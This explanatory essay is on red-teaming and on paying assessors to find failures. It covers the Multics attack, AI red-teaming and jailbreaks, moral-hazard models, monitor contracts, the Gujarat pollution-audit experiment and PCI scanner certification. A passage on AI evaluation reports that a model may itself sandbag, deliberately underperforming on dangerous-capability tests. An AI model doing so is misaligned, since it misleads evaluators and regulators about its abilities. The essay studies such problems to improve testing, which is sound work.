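# Adversarial red-teaming in security and AI evaluation: why assessors should be rewarded for finding failures

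## What is red-teaming, and how does it differ from an audit?

An assessment of a system is more reliable when the assessor gains by finding failures and loses nothing by reporting them. The gain can be money, reputation or a better job, and the same reasoning applies to a bank's network or a chatbot.

Red-teaming is the best-known kind of assessment in which the assessor's job is to make the system fail. A red team has permission to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that it can find weaknesses before a real adversary does. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the name goes back to Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security specialists adopted both colours, and still call the system's defenders the blue team.

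An assessor is anyone who tests or judges a system and reports on it, such as an auditor, evaluator, certifier or red team. The assessed party is the organisation whose system they test. Assessors work in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by the question each is meant to answer.

| Activity | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An assessor compares a system, or an organisation's records and practices, with stated requirements | Does it meet the requirements? |
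| Certification | An assessor tests and inspects a system, then formally declares that it meets a standard | Can others rely on it as meeting the standard? |
| Penetration test | Authorised testers search a defined system for exploitable flaws | Can someone break into this system? |
| Red-team exercise | A team pursues a real adversary's goal by whatever routes the agreed limits allow | Could an adversary reach this goal, and would the blue team notice? |
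| Bug bounty | The owner makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report | What can anyone who cares to look find? |

Auditors and certifiers start from written requirements. An auditor of a warehouse may confirm that every door has a lock of the approved type, while a red team trying to get the goods may send someone to the loading bay in a courier's jacket. Both reports can be correct, because the auditor has checked every door but only for its lock, while the red team has shown that one particular route works. The red team also has rules of engagement, the written limits on what it may attack, how and when, so some routes stay untried. In practice the activities mix, and a certifier may well require a penetration test before granting certification.

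### One attack that works, many that fail

When a red team breaks into a system, someone else can confirm the flaw by repeating the attack, so the finding doesn't depend on trust in the team. A clean report, in which the assessor states that no serious flaw turned up, doesn't establish that nobody can break in, because the team has tried only some of the possible attacks.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) told the US Air Force that "tiger teams", small groups of experts who set out to show that a computer system was insecure, were of questionable value. Their results depended heavily on who was in the team, and fixing the flaws they found gave no assurance that there were no others. If a team failed to get in, the security of the system was still "unknown". This last case was hypothetical at the time, since no tiger team that he knew of had ever failed.

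In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back on an attack they made for the Air Force. They write that penetration testing does find some classes of flaw for repair, but that a team that finds nothing has shown only that this particular team found nothing. How reassuring that result is depends on the detection probability, the chance that an assessor finds a flaw that is there. Skill, time, access to the system and effort all raise this probability, and the assessor's reward affects effort.

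### From the Ware report to the attack on Multics

Anderson's problem arose from shared computers. In the 1960s computers began serving many users at once through remote terminals, and the American armed forces wanted to handle classified and unclassified work on the same machine. In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, set up a task force to work out how to do this safely, chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out the task force's recommendations, which remained classified until 1975.

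Ware's task force recommended that no system handle classified material until experts had certified it by measuring, testing and evaluating its controls. It wanted the certifiers to come from outside the agency that would use the system and to be separate from those who designed or maintained it. For sensitive systems, it also wanted some deliberate, unannounced penetration attempts. Outside assessors and authorised attacks were therefore both part of certification from very early on. The task force acknowledged that certification was not yet a developed technique and that it was virtually impossible to verify that a large program was free of errors. Present-day certification schemes descend at least partly from this report, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How Certification Systems Fail*, a post by Cambridge security researchers who had found flaws in certified systems.

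Anderson had sat on Ware's technical panel, but by 1972 he thought the report might have done some harm, because its criteria for secure hardware and software were necessary but not sufficient. He argued that manufacturers had designed their controls to contain accidents, assuming nobody would deliberately try to seize the machine. They had then added protections piecemeal, so nobody could work out whether every part that needed a control had one. In his view, without a model of what "secure" meant, no known method of testing could show when a builder had achieved it. Anderson took "certify" to mean "be convinced", and he saw no way to certify the systems then on sale in that sense.

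His panel's remedy was to design security in from the start, around a component it called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. Users must not be able to tamper with the monitor, programs must not be able to bypass it, and it must be small enough for someone to prove it correct. The last condition matters most for certification, because assessors can then rely on a proof about a small piece of the system instead of a search for flaws.

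Multics was an operating system, the software that runs a computer and keeps users from interfering with one another. Its designers had made security a goal from the beginning. The Air Force wanted to use it in a Pentagon computer centre and proposed a joint project with its manufacturer, Honeywell, to strengthen its security. Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force then attacked the system to get evidence that it was not secure enough.

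As *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes, the two officers had little time, so they aimed to find one weakness in each of three areas: the hardware, the software, and the procedures staff used to run the system. They tried to work as a real spy would, taking or altering sensitive data without the staff noticing. They rehearsed their attacks on a duplicate system at an Air Force laboratory and then used them on the machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

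In the hardware, they found a case in which the machine skipped its check on who was allowed to read or change data. An engineering modification had introduced the error into every processor of that model. In the software, they looked for one weakness and found three. They impersonated other users, reached the password file and changed the records that should have revealed the intrusion. One early attempt crashed the MIT system, and the staff, who didn't know it was under attack, blamed a disk error.

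Karger and Schell estimated that their attack on Multics took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics had the necessary skill. They had kept no accounts at the time, and their estimates leave out some supporting work, such as breaking the password scrambling scheme. Even several times these amounts would have been trivial for a foreign intelligence service.

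They also planted a trap door, a hidden piece of code that opens the system to anyone who knows the secret key. They put a harmless version into the development system at MIT, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. Their report contained a hint of it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. In 2002 Karger and Schell argued that authorised hackers are useless against this kind of flaw, the one a professional spy would like best, because it does nothing for anyone who lacks the key. Such flaws are a hard case for attack-based testing, and this one came to light during an audit.

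In 1974, Karger and Schell judged Multics "not certifiably secure", though its design was significantly better than that of other systems of the day. They had stopped after finding a few flaws and had no doubt that more remained. If the best system available could be broken with so little effort, repairing flaws one by one would not make a system certifiable. They concluded, as Anderson had, that certification would have to rest on a core small enough to check completely.

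Some of this happened. Honeywell built improved access controls into the standard product, and these became the main worked example for one of the security classes in the Orange Book, the Pentagon's later criteria for trusted computers. Multics passed an evaluation in that class in 1985. But it was never rebuilt around a small core, because the Air Force ended its computer security work in 1976. Karger and Schell recall that Honeywell had meanwhile issued a press release falsely claiming that the problems were all fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. Karger and Schell were the attackers, and Honeywell's side of the story appears only through their account.

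Penetration teams continued to work despite the theoretical objections. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues broke into another shared computer system and observed, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, that penetration testing had become recognized as a cost-effective tool while the better designs were still to come.

### Red-teaming an AI model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by programmers as in ordinary software. Chatbots use large language models, which produce text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a separate filter over its replies. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what its safeguards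 are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are plain sentences that may take no technical skill to write.

Partly for that reason, people use "red-teaming" more loosely for AI than in security. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Some tried to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem, and others tried to extract a fake credit card number. CSET noted that this is more like stress-testing software than like an intruder's attack, and that it leaves out dangers such as the theft of the model itself.

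Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that the defining feature of red-teaming is imitating a real adversary, and that AI red teams often do not do this. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the red-teaming of computer networks. None of the AI papers mentioned a preparatory stage, in which a security team would settle the scope and rules of its attack, and none of the network papers mentioned an attack on an AI component. These counts show what researchers write up, which may differ from what teams do. Still, a company that says it has red-teamed a model could mean a few days of trying prompts or a long campaign by professionals.

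The two fields also differ in how easily flaws can be fixed. A small change to the code often removes an ordinary security flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered to fool a classifier, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. Bad news about an AI model may therefore be worse for the developer, who may have to choose between adding imperfect layers of protection and holding the product back.

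### Independence, accuracy and failures found

People who want better assessments tend to ask for independent assessors, whom the assessed party cannot reward or punish for the result. A driving examiner is independent in this sense if neither the learner nor the driving school has any say over her pay. This removes a reason to be lenient but gives her no reason to be attentive, because she earns the same even if she misses half the mistakes.

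A reward for accuracy works differently. If a weather forecaster's bonus depends on how closely his forecasts match the weather, he loses money for predicting a storm that never comes and for missing one that does. This works because each forecast can be checked the next day. Security assessments can't be checked on a predictable schedule. A flaw that nobody has found may stay hidden for years, and until it surfaces nobody can penalize the assessor who missed it.

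Assessors can also be rewarded for the failures they find. A publisher who pays a proofreader a fixed sum for every misprint gives her a reason to read slowly and no reason to declare a page clean. She will probably also claim payment for some correct commas, so the publisher needs someone to check her list. She can do the job well even if she isn't independent of the author, for example if she is the author's sister.

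The attack on Multics shows that assessors can be independent without being neutral. Karger and Schell did not depend on Honeywell, but the Air Force had ordered the attack to get evidence of weakness. Their lack of neutrality did little damage to their findings, because an attack that works will also work for a sceptic. Their eagerness would have mattered more if they had found nothing, because the Air Force would have wanted to know how hard they had tried, and a failure would have been most believable from a team that badly wanted to succeed.

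## Why should the assessor's reward affect what is found?

Whoever commissions an assessment can check the hours on the invoice, but not how carefully the assessor worked or whether she followed a tedious line of attack to its end or dropped it early. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one person has to make an effort, another benefits from it, and the second can't observe how much effort the first made.

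The assessor's effort is hidden, which matters most when she reports no flaws. The system may be sound, but she may also have searched badly, or found a flaw and not reported it. Poor searching and withholding findings are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose one system in five has a serious flaw. When the flaw is there, a careless assessor detects it with probability 0.3 and a diligent one with probability 0.9. Neither reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

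Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 have the flaw. Careless assessors find 60 of these flaws and miss 140, so they issue 940 clean reports, of which 140 are wrong. After a careless clean report, the chance of a flaw is therefore 140 in 940, or about 15%. Diligent assessors miss only 20 flaws and issue 820 clean reports, which leaves a chance of about 2.4%. (The calculation is an instance of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

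The chance of a flaw was 20% before anybody looked, so the reader learns very little from the careless assessor's report. Yet that report may match the diligent assessor's word for word. A customer who can't tell the assessors apart has to average over them. If half of them are careless, the chance of a flaw after any clean report is 9%. The diligent assessor has done more work for a report that customers trust no more than anyone else's.

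### The price of looking and the price of telling

Suppose the assessor earns the same fee whatever she reports. Let *c* be the extra burden of being diligent instead of careless, in time, staff and boredom. Let *b* be a bonus for a confirmed finding, meaning a flaw that someone else has reproduced or verified. Let *L* be the future business she expects to lose after an adverse report.

A careless search produces a finding with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and a diligent one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Diligence therefore raises the chance of a finding by 0.12, and each finding that she reports is worth *b* − *L* to her. She gains by being diligent only if

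0.12 × (*b* − *L*) > *c*

Once the assessor has found a flaw, she has already done the work, so *c* no longer affects her decision to report it. Reporting is then worthwhile as long as *b* is at least *L*.

Suppose diligence costs the assessor $6,000 and an adverse report costs her $30,000. The bonus then has to exceed that $30,000 by more than $50,000 (6,000 / 0.12), so it must be above $80,000.

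| Bonus for a confirmed finding | What the assessor does | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | Searches carelessly and keeps quiet about anything she finds | 20% |
| $30,000 to $80,000 | Searches carelessly and reports what she finds | 15% |
| Above $80,000 | Searches diligently and reports what she finds | 2.4% |

A $50,000 bonus could easily look successful even though assessors would still miss 70% of the flaws. They would report findings from time to time, all of them genuine, and nobody would be hiding anything.

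Independence alone leaves the same 15% chance of a flaw after a clean report, because an independent assessor, like the driving examiner, has an *L* of zero but no bonus. It does lower the bonus needed to make her diligent, to just above $50,000.

The $80,000 bonus is much larger than the $6,000 cost of the search, but a diligent assessor collects it in only 18% of her assessments, so the average payout is $14,400. Whoever pays it could recover part of that by lowering the flat fee. The bonus can also take forms other than cash. A researcher whose career advances with every flaw she publishes has a bonus of this kind, even if it isn't in any contract.

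These figures are invented, and real assessors can choose among more than two levels of effort. A risk-averse assessor would need a larger bonus. But with other figures, it would still take more money to get an assessor to look for failures than to get her to report the ones she finds.

### What bad news costs an assessor

The best evidence that *L* is above zero in practice comes from auditing. Auditors in the United States assess many companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate, and issue an adverse opinion if they find a serious weakness. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, found that audit offices that issue more adverse opinions grow more slowly. Their study concentrated on clients that had not received an adverse opinion, so the loss is not limited to the companies that did. Other companies seem to notice which offices are strict and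 take their business elsewhere.

An earlier version of the study used 13 years of data from 885 local offices of 358 audit firms, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. If an office reported a weakness at one or more clients, its total fees grew by about 8% less in the following year than they otherwise would have. This figure excludes any fees the office lost because the criticised clients left. The study was observational, and strict offices may differ from lenient ones in ways that also slow their growth, such as serving weaker local companies.

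A company may also drop its auditor over a single disappointing earnings figure. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes work by Eric Lohwasser, an accounting researcher there, who found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when reported earnings fell just short of what analysts expected. A stricter auditor leaves less room for the questionable adjustments that would have raised earnings to the expected level.

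In these cases the market imposes the loss, but the assessed party can also threaten the assessor with one. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model a monitor who faces such a threat. If the authorities step in whenever the monitor complains, the suspect can infer from their arrival that the monitor has talked, which makes the threat easier to carry out. Assessors are especially vulnerable when the assessed party both chooses and pays them, an arrangement that researchers tested in the Indian state of Gujarat.

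### Ethics and reputation

Many assessors would report a serious flaw even if doing so hurt them. In the model, conscience acts as an added penalty for concealment, so an honest assessor reports even when *b* is smaller than *L*. Conscience has less effect on how thoroughly she searches, because she can stop early, find nothing and sign a clean report without lying. Professional rules can require her to complete a list of steps, but an adversary isn't limited to that list, and a tired assessor may sincerely believe she has done enough.

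Reputation can help with both failures. A missed flaw may surface later and lose the assessor business. Her expected loss is the size of that loss multiplied by the chance that it happens, and it gives her the same incentive as the bonus because she avoids it by reporting the flaw. With no bonus, and *c* and *L* as before, she will be diligent if her expected loss from a missed flaw is more than $80,000. If the public learns of only one missed flaw in ten and connects it with her, the loss each time has to exceed $800,000.

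A large audit firm has at least that much to lose, and probably far more. A testing company with two employees has less to lose and could reopen under another name. The chance of discovery also varies widely between fields. When a bridge collapses, people ask who inspected it, but the trap door in Multics was found only by accident.

Some evidence suggests that bad publicity leads the audit firms with the most to lose to do better work. The University of Arkansas' *Tracking Auditing Firms' Response to Negative News* describes a study in which Cowle and her co-authors examined more than 4,000 negative articles about the four largest audit firms. After the coverage, the firms put more attention into their audits, and audit quality improved. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* reports that the effect was stronger for clients with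 problems like those in the news. In it, Cowle describes the firms as torn between appeasing current clients and protecting their reputations.

Investors and the press may therefore value an audit firm for being strict, while the companies that hire it may value it for being easy to deal with. Strict offices grow more slowly, which suggests that a reputation for being easy to deal with often brings in more business. A firm can also protect its reputation without searching any harder. *Auditors' reputations linked to client portfolio, study finds* (Jackson, 2020) reports that auditors who manage their reputations may charge risky clients more or choose their clients selectively. If careful firms turn away the riskiest clients, those clients may end up with the assessors who have the least reputation to lose.

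### Why pay for only one side of the argument?

A bonus for finding failures makes the assessor partisan. Courts routinely use partisans to seek the truth, odd as that seems. The prosecutor tries to establish guilt, the defence lawyer tries to prevent that, and neither has the job of finding out what happened.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason why the assessor's reward should affect what is found. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model before extending it. In the model, a decision maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo, and there may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. If evidence is found for only one option, she chooses that option. Otherwise, she keeps the status quo. She can't verify how hard anyone has searched or write a contract that depends on the evidence, so she has to tie people's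 pay to the decision itself.

Suppose that searching for evidence on one side of a decision costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds with probability 0.4. A neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the decision leaves the status quo. If she searches only on side A, her chance of earning it is 0.4. If she searches on both sides, her chance rises only to 0.48, because she will sometimes find evidence for both and the two will cancel out. The reward must be $12,500 for that extra 0.08 to be worth another $1,000 of effort. She collects it 48% of the time, so the decision maker pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work.

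Suppose instead that each side has its own advocate, who earns a reward only if her side prevails. That happens when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of about $4,170 is enough to make her search, and the two advocates together cost about $2,000 on average. Their cost advantage over the neutral investigator grows as searches become more productive. If a search succeeds at least half the time, a second search no longer improves the neutral investigator's chances of earning the reward, so no reward of this kind will make her search twice.

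The result depends on assumptions that Beniers and colleagues state: the searchers can neither forge nor conceal evidence, and the decision maker can observe the evidence even though she can't base a contract on it. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) explains that when such conditions fail, advocates may suppress evidence that hurts their case or fabricate evidence that helps it, and the two sides may duplicate each other's research. Stephenson thinks the benefits of the extra searching will often outweigh these problems.

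He also gives a case in which the argument for advocates fails. A legislature will abandon the status quo only if two pieces of information, X and Y, both point the same way. If it assigns X to one advocate and Y to her opponent, neither will search, because each knows that her own half can't win the argument and that her opponent has no reason to supply the other half. A neutral researcher assigned both might well have searched. Something similar could happen in security, where a serious break-in may require two flaws together. Two rival testers who each examine half the system, and earn money only for complete break-ins, could both decide that the search isn't worth starting.

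*Advocates* only partly supports paying assessors for failures. In its model, neutral investigators are hard to motivate because opposite findings cancel out, but failed attacks don't cancel out a successful break-in. The model fits better where a finding is a matter of judgement, such as whether a chatbot's answer would help a poisoner. It also assumes that nobody can pay for evidence directly, but a bonus for a confirmed finding is such a payment. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. In that extension, hiring partisans still costs less than hiring impartial agents.

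The company that built a system already acts as its advocate, since its staff have every reason to collect evidence that it is sound. If the assessor is neutral, nobody gains by making the case against the system. The company can also correct some of the bias that comes from rewarding an assessor for finding flaws. The assessor may be tempted to leave out that her attack worked once in fifty tries, or only with a password that no outsider would have, but the company knows its own system and can usually point this out.

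Differences of opinion can motivate an assessor much as pay does. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different view of the facts. He searches harder than an adviser who agreed with her would, because he expects the evidence to change her mind and knows that if he reports nothing, she will suspect him of withholding evidence for her own view. The disagreement also leads him to withhold such evidence sometimes, but Che and Kartik find that the decision maker still does best to choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. By this reasoning, someone who doubts that a system is safe may test it better than an admirer would for the same fee.

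### Who checks the finder?

The argument so far assumes that only confirmed findings earn the bonus. Without that condition, an assessor could earn more by inventing flaws than by looking for them. With a bonus of $90,000 and the same $30,000 loss of business, a diligent assessor nets an average of $4,800 beyond her flat fee, while one who makes up a flaw nets $60,000 every time. Even if a checker wrongly accepts only one invented flaw in twenty, each is worth $3,000 on average. The checking therefore has to be good, and somebody has to pay for the time spent on bad claims.

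Sometimes the only way to check an assessor's work is to redo it. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. In an earlier working paper, Rahman (2010) introduces the problem with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and tell her about any mismatch. If she pays him extra for reporting either a mismatch or a correct till, he will report whichever pays more without counting. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

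In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on certain nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage until he has counted.

If Ann takes money one night in ten and Bob's wage for a correct report is the same either way, he can say "no mismatch" every night without counting and still get paid nine times out of ten. In the formal version of the contract, Rahman therefore makes the payment larger for the rarer case. Suppose Bob considers counting $10 worth of trouble. Ann could offer him $100 for a correct report on nights when she has taken money, and about $11 on other nights. Making the same guess every night would then earn him about $10 on average, whichever guess he chose. Counting would earn him about $20, or $10 after subtracting the trouble, which is the same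 as guessing. Slightly higher payments would therefore make counting the better choice.

Suppose a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann hasn't touched it. Under the deal, Bob loses that night's pay if he reports the theft. But he can't tell the waiter's theft from one of Ann's tests, so as long as most mismatches are tests, he does best to report them all. This only works if the mismatches Ann plants look like real ones.

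Rahman points out that people already use such contracts. The agency that runs American airport security projects images of bombs onto its inspectors' screens and smuggles weapons past them. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand in the full amount. Clients who pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the quality of images include some whose quality they already know. Someone who commissions a security assessment could likewise plant a known flaw, which would also help to estimate the assessor's detection probability.

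As systems improve, flaws become rarer and the bonus needed to motivate diligence grows. Planted flaws would also solve this problem. In the worked example, diligence raised the chance of a finding by 0.12 because a fifth of the systems had a flaw. If only one system in fifty has one, diligence raises the chance by 0.012 and the bonus has to exceed $530,000. Rahman describes the extreme case with a worker and a monitor. If the worker never shirks, the monitor has no reason to check, and once the monitor stops checking, the worker has no reason to work. The employer solves this by secretly asking the worker to shirk now and then, so that the monitor always has something to find.

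Rahman sets out the contract's limits. The rarer the tests, the larger the payments have to be. With one test in a hundred nights, Ann would owe Bob $1,000 for catching it. The contract also fails if the people in on the secret tell the monitor, and nothing stops the monitor from buying the information from them. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a chain of guardians who monitor one another, have no ethical motives and can make corrupt bargains with their neighbours to waive punishments. He concludes that if rewards and punishments are limited, "no one" will guard the guardians. His result leaves a role for ethics. Pay can strengthen an honest assessor's motives, but if everyone can be bribed, the scheme may need larger payments than anyone could afford.

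### When the assessed party hides its flaws

A company that expects an assessor who is well rewarded for finding flaws can repair them before she arrives, which is the desired result. It can also make them harder to find, for example by delaying her access or writing the rules of engagement to exclude the weakest part of the system.

Suppose hiding lowers a diligent assessor's detection probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves a careless one's at 0.3. The chance that a flaw remains after a diligent search and a clean report rises from 2.4% to 11%. Diligence now adds only 0.04 to the chance of a finding, so the bonus must exceed $180,000 to induce it. Even then, the assessor will miss half the flaws. A larger bonus can induce more effort, but it can't give her access to what the company has hidden.

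Whether a company cheats by raising or lowering its score depends on who reads the result. According to *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter on AI model testing from Stanford AIMS Lab, developers have reason to inflate scores when customers and investors read them, for instance by letting the test questions into the training data. When a regulator wants to know whether a model has dangerous abilities, developers have reason to score low, because a low score makes the product look safe. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and the chapter notes that the model itself may also do it.

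The chapter's proposed remedy for sandbagging is adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to draw out the model's best possible performance, so the finding is a high score. An assessor on a flat fee can record the first low score and stop, while one who earns more for a higher confirmed score has a reason to try again with better prompts.

Assessors may also help to hide flaws. The same chapter describes organisations that rank AI models and let favoured developers test privately beforehand or withdraw results they dislike. It attributes part of the problem to who pays for such evaluations and whether the payer wants an honest answer.

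## What happens when the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor?

A factory that has to show it isn't polluting too much usually hires its own auditor. In this client-pays arrangement, the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who reports problems may not get the next contract. Regulators, investors and customers then rely on a report that the assessed party paid for. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. Their experiment changed the arrangement for about half the factories in one such market.

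### Auditing factories in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes. The firm sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

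The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the audits were useless and reviewed them only as a formality. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed their fees had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

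The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. Each of the 233 plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Every reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced check, in which staff from an engineering college measured the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks.

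In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old arrangement. They did not warn the auditors, and the results did not affect the auditors' pay.

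These last checks showed how bad the old audits were. For particulates, the small particles and droplets in boiler fumes, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the checkers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the checkers' readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the checkers' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

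The auditors also reported fewer very low particulate readings than the checkers found. An auditor who measured carefully and lied only to protect clients would have had no reason to leave these out. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. If so, the auditors were skipping proper measurements as well as hiding violations.

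Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the checkers' readings.

Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This means the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

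### What happened to the pollution

A separate survey measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new arrangement than at those in the old one. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

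The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. When readings were less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

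The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old arrangement with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They think the high readings were genuine, because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also well above average.

A parallel experiment tested whether more inspections would have worked as well. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two to four per plant per year. Plants received more citations for violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. More frequent inspections may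 have reduced pollution, but any effect was harder to detect than that of changing the auditors' incentives.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because each treated plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues plausibly argue that the parts worked only in combination. In their view, with unannounced checks alone, auditors would still have won business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would have done little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Given only a higher fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or handed some of it back to the plant.

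Better pay probably doesn't explain why the auditors were more honest. The new fee was nearly double what plants had been paying, an average increase of 21,000 rupees, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. Most auditors therefore made little or no extra profit from switching to honest work. The higher fee mainly paid for measurements that the old one hadn't covered.

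The accuracy bonus began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the treated plants had fallen from season to season during the first year. When the bonus began, reported pollution there jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful even after they no longer depended on the plants for their fees. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomly choose who got the bonus, and something else could have changed at the treated plants at the same time.

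The bonus rewarded accuracy rather than finding failures, since an auditor earned it by matching the checker's reading whether the plant was clean or dirty. This worked because a second person could measure the pollution again a few days later. A clean security report is harder to check. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence for using independent assessors whose work is checked, but it only indirectly supports paying assessors for each failure they find.

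The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that in the longer run the checkers might begin colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, an estimate that rests mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Scanning a shop with known flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, used planted flaws to test the companies that certify online shops.

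Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card details to meet a common security standard. An online shop fills in a questionnaire about itself and pays a company to scan its website for flaws every quarter. It needs a certificate from the scan to keep its account with its bank. Only merchants with more than a million transactions a year may also need an auditor's visit. A council set up by the card companies approves scanning companies after they pay a fee and pass a test on websites with known flaws.

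Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop called BuggyCart, with no real customers, and put 35 flaws into it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the standard required shops to repair 26 of the 29. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the council. After each scan they repaired only what the company insisted on, then ordered another scan, until the shop got its certificate.

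| Scanner | Price | Approved? | Flaws detected, of 29 | Detected, but no repair required | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 7 | 20 |

(The counts don't add up exactly, partly because repairing one flaw sometimes removed another. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment, so the two had the same results.)

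All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, including some they had detected. Every company's scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the whole internet, which requires an automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Four of the six listed it as a minor point and issued the certificate anyway. A company that wants its customers to pass would be expected to do this, but the four may also have misjudged the severity.

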